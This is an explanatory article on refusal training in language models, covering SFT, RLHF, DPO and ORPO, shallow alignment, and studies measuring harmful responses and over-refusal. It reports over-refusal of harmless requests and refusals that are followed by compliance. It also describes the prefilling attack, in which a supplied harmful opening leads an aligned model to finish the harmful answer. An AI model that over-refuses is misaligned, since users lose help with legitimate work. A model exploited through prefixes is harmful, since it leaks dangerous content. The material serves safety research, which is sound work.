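# Refusal training in language models: why refusals can come too late or be suppressed, and how to judge safety fine-tuning

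## How a language model answers, and what a refusal is

Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a language model decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers collect such requests, write a refusal to each, and train the model to imitate these refusals. Ordinarily this works, and the model responds to a dangerous request by saying it can't help. It can fail because a model produces text one small piece at a time and can't take a piece back. The model chooses only the next piece at each step, but whether its answer counts as a refusal depends on the whole text.

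### One token at a time

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the answer.

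The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a request *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

Every factor after the first depends on both the request and the answer so far. The same model therefore has a different input five words into an apology than five words into a set of instructions, even if the user typed the same request.

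The software still has to choose a token from these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier 2026 draft of the same textbook, explains that chat systems rarely use it because the text is generic and repetitive, and the same input always yields the same output. They usually sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and raising it evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four candidates are almost equally likely.

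Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "Sorry" as the first token of its answer to a harmful request. Under greedy decoding, it will always open with "Sorry". Under sampling, about two answers in a hundred will open some other way, and an evaluator who tests only with greedy decoding will never see them.

A language model can't delete words it has already generated. It can write that it should not have said something, but the earlier words stay in its input. If the service displays text as it arrives (streaming), the user has already read those words, even if the company running the service later removes them from the screen.

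Services can limit this with checks outside the model. They can hold text back before the user sees it. By default, Amazon's cloud service buffers each chunk of an answer and scans it before sending it, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). A checker that needs the complete answer must either keep the user waiting or let harmful text out before withdrawing it, as *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains. A guard model, which is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe, can instead check the answer as it streams and cut it off midway. Partial text is harder to judge, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, so *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to predict whether the likely continuation will be harmful.

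A response cut off by a classifier can look like a refusal in the logs, but only a refusal written by the model itself is evidence about refusal training. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", possibly after some text has been sent, whereas the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text.

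### From base model to aligned model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the later training stages, Nathan Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Jurafsky and Martin give a plainer example of failing to answer. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request about gravity.

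Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble pairs of requests and good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token. In symbols, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

where *y*\* is the written response and π is the probability the model assigns to its next token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each written token, given the request and the written tokens before it. Refusals enter the data here as one more type of good response. The specimen that Jurafsky and Martin print opens with an apology, gives a legal and ethical reason, and ends by declining.

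SFT shows a model what to write and never what to avoid. Preference training supplies the missing half. Its data pair each request with two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and for a harmful request the chosen response may be a refusal and the rejected one a compliant answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert sets it out, the training maximises

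$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the reference model}$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the one produced by SFT. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The reward is a single score for the whole response.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to much the same place without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves. Take the probability that the model now gives a response, divide it by the probability that the reference model gives the same response, and call the logarithm of that ratio the response's gain, *g*. The loss for one pair is then

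$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_{\text{chosen}} - g_{\text{rejected}}\,]\big)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one does. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, and Lambert puts its results at roughly 80% or more of the final performance.

Current recipes usually add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks answers that are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes an open recipe that runs SFT, then DPO, then this stage. The number of instruction examples has also grown, by Lambert's count from about 10,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for the open Tülu 3 recipe in 2024.

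An aligned model is one that has been fine-tuned to be helpful and safe, whether or not the training succeeded.

An aligned model still just continues a sequence of tokens, so it needs a chat template to mark whose turn it is. The template is a fixed format that wraps each message in marker tokens and joins the conversation into one string, usually ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that without this last marker, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying. The guide shows two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral base model that use different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The same software can also supply the start of an answer for the model to continue. Developers use this for harmless purposes such as forcing a data format. The prefix test uses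 it to supply the start of a harmful response, and the evaluator looks at what the model writes next.

### Registering harm, beginning to refuse, withholding

In everyday speech, "refuse" can mean three separate things: the model detects that a request is harmful, it begins a refusal, or it withholds the requested content throughout its answer.

"Register" need only mean that the numbers inside the network differ between harmful and harmless requests, consistently enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025) found that this signal is distinct from the signal for refusing, and *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation. According to the researchers' summary of the NeurIPS paper, the two signals appear at different points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, the internal states group by whether the request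 is harmful. At the last token of the template that follows, they group by whether the model will refuse or comply, so a harmful request that the model will accept sits among the harmless ones it will accept. A model can therefore carry the signal for harm and comply anyway, which is a suppressed refusal. It can also refuse a request whose internal state groups with the harmless ones. This is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Lambert's example is a user asking how to kill a Linux process, meaning stop a program.

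A model begins a refusal in the first few words of its answer, and those words are easy to mistake for a complete refusal. The same researchers mostly counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases. A reader of the summary objected that producing a refusal word is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the signal they had found may be for producing refusal words rather than for declining to answer, and they left open whether models represent "declining to answer" at all.

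Withholding is what a safety team is actually after, and only the complete answer can show it.

### Four answers to one request

Suppose developers have trained a bakery's AI assistant to keep the recipe for its lemon cake secret, and a customer asks for it. The recipe has four steps and represents harmful content in this example.

| Kind of answer | Schematic answer | Opens by declining | Recipe given |
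|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | "Sorry, I can't share that recipe. I can help you choose a cake." | Yes | None |
| Late refusal | "Zest two lemons. Beat the butter with the sugar. Actually, I can't share this recipe." | No | Half |
| Refusal followed by compliance | "Sorry, I can't share that recipe. In general, though, you zest two lemons, beat the butter with the sugar, fold in the flour and bake for an hour." | Yes | All |
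| Full compliance | "Of course. Zest two lemons, beat the butter with the sugar, fold in the flour and bake for an hour." | No | All |

A program that checks only the opening of a response will count one that refuses and then complies as a success, even though the customer gets the entire recipe. If the program instead searches the whole response for a refusal phrase, it will also pass a response that refuses late.

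How bad a late refusal is depends on what the model has already revealed. Stopping after two steps of the recipe protects the secret if it was the baking time, but not if it was the number of lemons, which the model had already given. Stopping halfway is still better than not stopping, and it may be the best outcome left once an answer has started badly.

When the assistant complies fully, it may have had no internal sign that the recipe was secret, or it may have had one and written the recipe anyway. The answer can be identical word for word in both cases, but the two failures would need different fixes.

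### Why a good refusal rate does not settle the matter

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR, in 2025) gives the best-known account of how refusal training falls short. Alignment is shallow when safety training has changed the base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to produce an opening refusal. After those tokens, the aligned model behaves much like the base model, so an answer that starts without a refusal tends to go on to give the harmful content.

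One likely cause is the training data. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) points out that refusal words come at the very start of the safe answers that models imitate, so the models get no practice at refusing later in an answer.

If the claim holds for a given model, its refusal rate can be excellent and still say little about its safety. Write *R* for the event that an answer opens with a refusal. Then

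$$P(\text{harm}) = P(R)\,P(\text{harm} \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } R)$$

A refusal rate based on how answers open estimates *P*(*R*) but neither conditional probability. The first conditional probability covers answers that open with a refusal and then comply. The second covers answers that open some other way, because of an unlucky sample, an unusual request or a prefix already in place. Shallow alignment would leave this second probability high.

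More ordinary testing is a slow way to learn how a model behaves when its answer doesn't open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Only about 13 answers opened in any other way, which is very little evidence, and some of those may have been refusals in different words. A refusal rate measured only on harmful requests also doesn't measure how much less helpful the training made the model, because a model that declined everything, including the Linux question, would score 100%.

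## Writing refusal examples and choosing a training method

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a team has to produce example answers and choose a training method. Even small changes to the wording of those answers can matter. In one comparison below, deleting the apology from 256 training examples cut over-refusal by roughly 40 to 50%.

### Building the dataset

Most teams start from public collections of harmful requests. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) took harmful and benign prompts from four such collections. Another language model often writes the safe answers. For its next model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA wrapped each unsafe prompt in text that leads a model to answer safely, then used a content-safety classifier to filter out bad answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds an explicit policy for how to respond in different sensitive situations, so that the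 answers don't contradict each other.

The team then mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction data, so that the model learns to help as well as to refuse. The proportion of safety examples varies widely. Nemotron Nano 2 had about 2,000, alongside 2 million science examples and 1.5 million conversations, which is less than a tenth of one percent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 4,000, alongside 822,000 conversations involving software tools. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the open Tülu 3 mixture has over 100,000 safety examples out of 939,000, or about 11%. Research experiments use even higher proportions, such as the balanced mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), where half of the 10,000 records are safety prompts. These figures cover only supervised fine-tuning, and a company can add more safety training afterwards.

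Training then minimises the supervised loss from the previous section. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write it in a form that shows exactly which tokens count:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \delta_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token in the example, but δ is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for all others, including those in the request. The model therefore uses the request as context but isn't trained to predict it. An answer token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 3.9 if the probability is 0.02. The formula gives no extra weight to tokens that matter for safety, so the word that determines whether the model refuses has the same weight as the final full stop.

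An and colleagues also trained models on answers alone, including refusals that explained which rule a request had broken. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on full request-answer pairs. So the base models could probably already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, and fine-tuning mainly gave them a way to respond.

### How much safety data to use

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that a small set of safety examples made open models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests.

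Later work has shown that the proportions of the training data matter as well as the number of examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes how the developers of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model upset these proportions by accident. They raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 without changing the amount of general data, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people asking how to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of answering them. They compared these versions on only 34 over-refusal questions, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

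*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found the same tension. It kept the safety data at 4,000 pairs and varied the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. More general data preserved more of the model's general ability but reduced the safety gain.

Harmless requests that look harmful seem especially useful as training examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained only on adversarial requests refused 74–84% of benign requests written in the same style. Adding one harmless look-alike for each harmful request reduced this to 30–51%. For the version trained on the hardest requests, the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded requests, rose modestly, from 2.1% to 5.1%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) searched over combinations and settled on the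 same one-to-one ratio, with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 aimed at reducing over-refusal.

A share of safety data that works for one dataset may not work for another. *DataRx* (2026) found that a larger share usually reduced harm and increased over-refusal, but with one dataset it sometimes increased harm. The paper suggests that the examples in that dataset covered too narrow a range of risks. A team therefore has to try several shares on its own data.

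### Refusals, reasons, or both

The simplest target answer is a bare refusal. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) paired 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals, used in rotation, and added 80 benign instructions with normal answers. It is also common to give a reason. Kim and Kim found in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) that 1,922 of 2,163 answers in the dataset behind *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* open with a refusal and then explain it.

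Kim and Kim wanted to know which part of such an answer causes over-refusal. They used a larger model to rewrite the answers in 256 safety examples, producing several versions of each. One version kept only the refusal statement, another only the reasons, and a third both. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned base models from four families. They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon.

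| Training answer | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful responses | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Mistral-7B: harmful responses | Mistral-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reasons | 2% / 2% | 60% | 1% / 0% | 48% |
| Refusal only | 3% / 2% | 54% | 5% / 1% | 45% |
| Reasons only | 2% / 6% | 35% | 4% / 6% | 24% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% / 5% | 25% | 6% / 8% | 16% |

The paired figures are for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Over-refusal here includes evasive or half-hearted answers to harmless requests.

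Leaving out the refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal, and reasons that named the requested act reduced it more than generic ones did. Harmful responses to MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% on Llama and from 0% to 6% on Mistral, but that increase depends partly on the judge. When Kim and Kim rescored the answers with GPT-5.1, the reasons-only models and the models trained on both parts differed by at most three percentage points, in no consistent direction. On four other benchmarks, which include adversarially worded requests, the reasons-only models did no worse on average. Leaving out the refusal statement may make models slightly less safe, but the drop in over-refusal is much larger.

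Length doesn't explain the result, because Llama's over-refusal was 31% even when the reasons were cut to a single sentence, about as long as a bare refusal. The pattern also held on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where over-refusal was 29% with reasons only and 48% with both reasons and a refusal.

Kim and Kim's explanation is that a model easily learns to attach a fixed phrase to alarming words. They tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only answer. Llama's over-refusal rose from 35% to 55%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using fifteen different refusal wordings gave 45% over-refusal, better than using one fixed wording but worse than using none.

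In another test, they added the refusal statement only to answers to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88% when trained with reasons only. Models trained with the statement on other words still answered 88–90% of these requests. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because compliance on those requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was paired with a different word, and only slightly further, to 36%, when it was paired with "money".

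Refusal statements can't be the only cause of over-refusal, though. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) found that over-refusal also grew under a training method that used no refusal examples.

### The most helpful answer that stays safe

OpenAI changed the target more radically for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to sort requests into "answer" and "refuse" fails on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one version of a hazardous technical question but flatly refused another that asked for the same information.

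Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. In the supervised stage, the model imitates answers of three kinds: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and a constructive alternative. OpenAI generates these examples with its written safety policy in view, an approach that a later section covers. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how helpful an answer is (*h*) and another scores how well it follows the policy (*s*), each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

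$$r = h \times s$$

With invented scores, a bare refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Detailed but dangerous instructions might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. Safe general guidance with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 would get 0.6, more than either. One weakness of using the product is that a fully helpful answer that mildly breaks the policy, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7, would get 0.7, more than the safe guidance. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety model scores borderline answers.

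Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, but otherwise identically. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when prompts were dual-use and about as safe when they were clearly benign or clearly malicious, though it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition.

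Human reviewers provide a better check, because they compared the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version.

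The remaining failures were also less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology-related prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, but the difference within the controlled pair was in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues report over-refusal only through helpfulness scores, not as a rate, so their results can't be compared directly with Kim and Kim's.

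This kind of answer is more important when someone mentions self-harm, because a flat refusal can itself do harm. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that about 500 examples were enough to teach a model to respond supportively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

Judging the answer doesn't guarantee consistency. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched prompts with the same task but different apparent intent. Some models looked safe on average but changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, or gave unsafe answers in abstract form.

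### Imitation, reasoning or preferences

The same safety data can also go into different training methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three of them on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the safe answer
- reasoning-augmented SFT, which imitates a written chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe, followed by the answer
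- ORPO, a preference method that trains on chosen and rejected answers

ORPO adds a preference term to the imitation loss and, unlike DPO, needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{chosen}) - \beta \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(\text{chosen})}{\mathrm{odds}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

The odds of an answer are *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. The second term falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 0.1.

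Both supervised methods used 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Comparing ORPO with the other two therefore means comparing different data as well as different methods.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
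| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

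Plain imitation produced the most over-refusal on every model and still left a harmful-response rate of at least 35% on WildJailbreak. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal and helped a lot on StrongREJECT, which combines direct requests with several kinds of disguise, but made little difference on WildJailbreak. ORPO had the lowest harm figures throughout, though its lead over reasoning SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT score is too small to be meaningful. It also refused about a third of the harmless requests on all three models.

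Llama's exam scores also differed by training method. On 200 multiple-choice questions, it scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after reasoning SFT and 28.5% after ORPO. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether refusal in each model depends on a few components, which is separate from how many tokens into an answer refusal still works. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They ran a model on a harmful request and a harmless one, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference between refusing and complying moved. A score of 1 means the swap moved the preference all the way, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means the component works against refusal.

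On Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from a single attention head (−0.33), and the largest after reasoning SFT came from a single MLP block (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect over several blocks. On Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly, with scores between +0.24 and +0.47, while reasoning SFT again gave an uneven pattern, with one block at −0.44. On Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

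Reasoning therefore didn't reliably spread refusal across more components, and on Llama a single block had an effect close to the maximum. By another measure, though, refusal looked more spread out after reasoning SFT on Llama and Qwen. The internal difference between harmful and harmless requests grew gradually through the layers, whereas after SFT and ORPO it peaked in the middle.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three properties they wanted: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety gains that don't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. Llama clearly lacked the second, since pushing its internal activity towards refusal lowered its exam score to between 0% and 4%, whichever method had trained it. Editing single attention heads gave no useful improvement on Gemma and made Llama repeat itself.

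The case against ORPO on Gemma is less convincing. The model's refusal was well spread, and pushing its activity away from refusal across several layers cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, with almost no change in harm or exam scores. ORPO failed mainly because the model over-refused before any intervention and because editing one head didn't help. "No method had all three" fairly summarizes the results for nine fine-tuned models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, but those results don't show that the three properties conflict in principle. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the online reinforcement learning that many companies use.

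### Where the refusal goes

Standard refusal data puts the refusal at the start of the answer, whether or not it also gives reasons. Kim and Kim measured how strongly this fixes the opening by calculating the entropy of Llama's first answer token, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. On harmful requests, the entropy was 0.04 after training on refusals with reasons and 1.11 after training on reasons alone.

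They also moved the refusal statement to the middle or end of the training answer, which lowered Llama's over-refusal from 60% to about 45%. But the text before the refusal gave reasons against the request, so the answer was still safe from its first word. To learn to stop partway through a harmful answer, a model needs recovery examples, which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

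## Why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens

A base model will often write a refusal if it is given the first few words. Qi and colleagues showed this by giving 330 harmful requests to two base models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They started every answer with the same refusal phrase and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base: harmful responses | Gemma-7B base: harmful responses |
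|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no phrase supplied, the aligned versions of the two models gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time, so supplying five words brought the models with no safety training roughly level with them. Qi and colleagues argue that a base model learns in pretraining that text which begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfill it. The choice of words still matters. "I apologize" can begin many kinds of sentence, and it left about one answer in seven harmful.

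A rough calculation shows how good a model could look if training changed only its opening. Suppose the base model opened with the best phrase in the table as often as Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with a refusal, 96.1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before. Its harmful-response rate would be

$$0.961 \times 2.1\% + 0.039 \times 68.6\% \approx 4.7\%$$

That is a fall from 68.6% to under 5%, from training that changed nothing after the first few words.

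### The shortcut

Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they illustrate it with an extreme case. Write *h* for a particular harmful answer and *h*₁ for its first token. The probability of the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training could set the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never give this answer on its own, but if something else supplied the first token, the model would always produce the rest.

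Real training doesn't reach exactly 0, but the same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 tokens long and training makes it 500 times less likely. Training could do this by cutting the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.001, or by cutting the probability of every token by about 6%, with the lost probability going to a refusal. In ordinary use, both models would give the full answer equally rarely. But if someone supplies the first ten tokens, the first model completes the answer as readily as it did before training, while the second is still about 270 times less likely to complete it than before.

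A training objective that depends only on the probability of the whole answer gives these two models the same score. The first also requires changing only one prediction instead of a hundred.

The phrase experiment shows only that the shortcut is available. The evidence that developers' training takes it comes from token-by-token comparisons of aligned and base models, which differ most in the first few tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues don't claim that the shortcut explains every weakness of aligned models.

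### Why training leaves the shortcut in place

Supervised fine-tuning can't correct the shortcut because the refusals in its data start at the first token. People writing example refusals wouldn't normally begin with half of a harmful answer, so no term in the loss depends on what the model does after a harmful opening.

Reinforcement learning can also leave the later tokens mostly unchanged, even though the model writes its own answers and the reward applies to the whole text. As Qi and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces other openings. If one answer in a thousand opens some other way, 10,000 sampled answers contain only about ten from which the model could learn how to continue after such an opening. Earlier in training, when the model still complies often, the reward penalises harmful answers, but changing the opening is enough to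 avoid that penalty.

DPO is a partial exception because the rejected answer in a pair can be a complete harmful response, so its later tokens also affect the loss. But they affect it only through the whole answer's total log-probability, so a large drop at the first token can substitute for smaller drops at later ones.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the point about reinforcement learning into a theorem. Training changes a model's parameters by following the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would most improve the objective. Let *H*ₜ be the harm expected from the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. Young proves that the harm gradient contributed by token *t* is

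$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(H_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is taken over the possible choices of token *t*. If every choice leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the token contributes nothing.

For example, suppose an answer that opens with "Sorry" has an expected harm of 0.02, and one that opens with "Sure" has an expected harm of 0.9. The first word changes the expected harm a lot, so the gradient there can be large. Twenty tokens into a refusal, every plausible next word might leave the expected harm at 0.01, so training would not make any of them more likely. Young calls the last position that can still affect harm the "harm horizon" and shows that the gradient is exactly zero beyond it. If later tokens do have a small effect, the gradient there is small.

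Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that more data or better optimisation therefore wouldn't remove it. This assumes that the first few tokens determine how harmful the answer will be, which is only approximately true. In the table above, between 1% and 16% of the answers that opened with a refusal phrase were still harmful. In the bakery example, stopping after two steps of the recipe reveals less than finishing it. If the reward scored those two answers differently, later tokens would receive a gradient whenever the model wrote such answers during training.

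The horizon may come partly from the data used to train the reward. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues from a different group, reports that the signal that separates preferred from rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to judge an answer mostly by how it starts, even when the harm comes later.

### The gradient argument

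The contexts missing from the training data explain why models get no practice at stopping a harmful answer, but not why the later tokens of an ordinary refusal have so little effect on the model. Refusals can be long (Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token one from Llama-2-7B-Chat), and supervised fine-tuning trains on every token.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that most of those tokens are too predictable to teach the model much. They define *autoregressive consistency* as a base model's tendency to become nearly certain of the next token once it has seen enough of a text. Formally, for any small number ε there is a position *t*_c after which

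$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

The key assumption is that this holds for the answers in safety data, both refusals and harmful responses. The argument then has four steps:

1. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. When one token already has a probability above 1 − ε, changing the logits barely changes the probabilities. The squared size of the response is below 2ε.
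2. If changing the parameters moves the logits by at most a factor *C*, it moves these probabilities by less than *C*√(2ε).
3. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are both built from token-level terms of this kind. Tokens after *t*_c therefore contribute little, and the early tokens dominate.
4. A small update leaves the later predictions almost as confident as before, so the same reasoning applies to the next update, with a slightly larger ε.

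Alignment is shallow in that, after a fixed number of sufficiently small updates, the model's predictions for later tokens stay within a chosen distance of the base model's.

Here is an example of the third step. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the target token's logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model currently gives that token. Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its answer, and later gives "request" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot fulfill your". The gradient has size 0.98 for "Sorry" and 0.02 for "request", so the first token gets 49 times as strong a push, even though the loss weights both tokens equally.

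### How predictable the later tokens really are

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. They measured the probability the base model gave each successive token. For both kinds of response, it rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, but nearer 0.5 than 1.

They describe this as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption, not a literal check of it. They also point out, fairly, that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where several words would often do equally well. Still, replacing 0.98 with 0.5 changes the worked example a lot:

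| | Probability of target token | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Later token, as assumed | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Later token, nearer the measurements | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratio falls from 49 to about 2. Averaging doesn't cause the drop, because an average probability of 0.5 always gives an average logit gradient of 0.5, even if some tokens have probabilities near 1 and others near 0.

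The theorem itself gives no useful guarantee at that level. The squared size of the response in step 1 cannot exceed 0.25, whatever the probabilities are, so a bound of 2ε adds information only when ε is below 0.125. This requires later tokens to have probabilities above 0.875. At 0.5 the bound is 1, four times the largest possible value.

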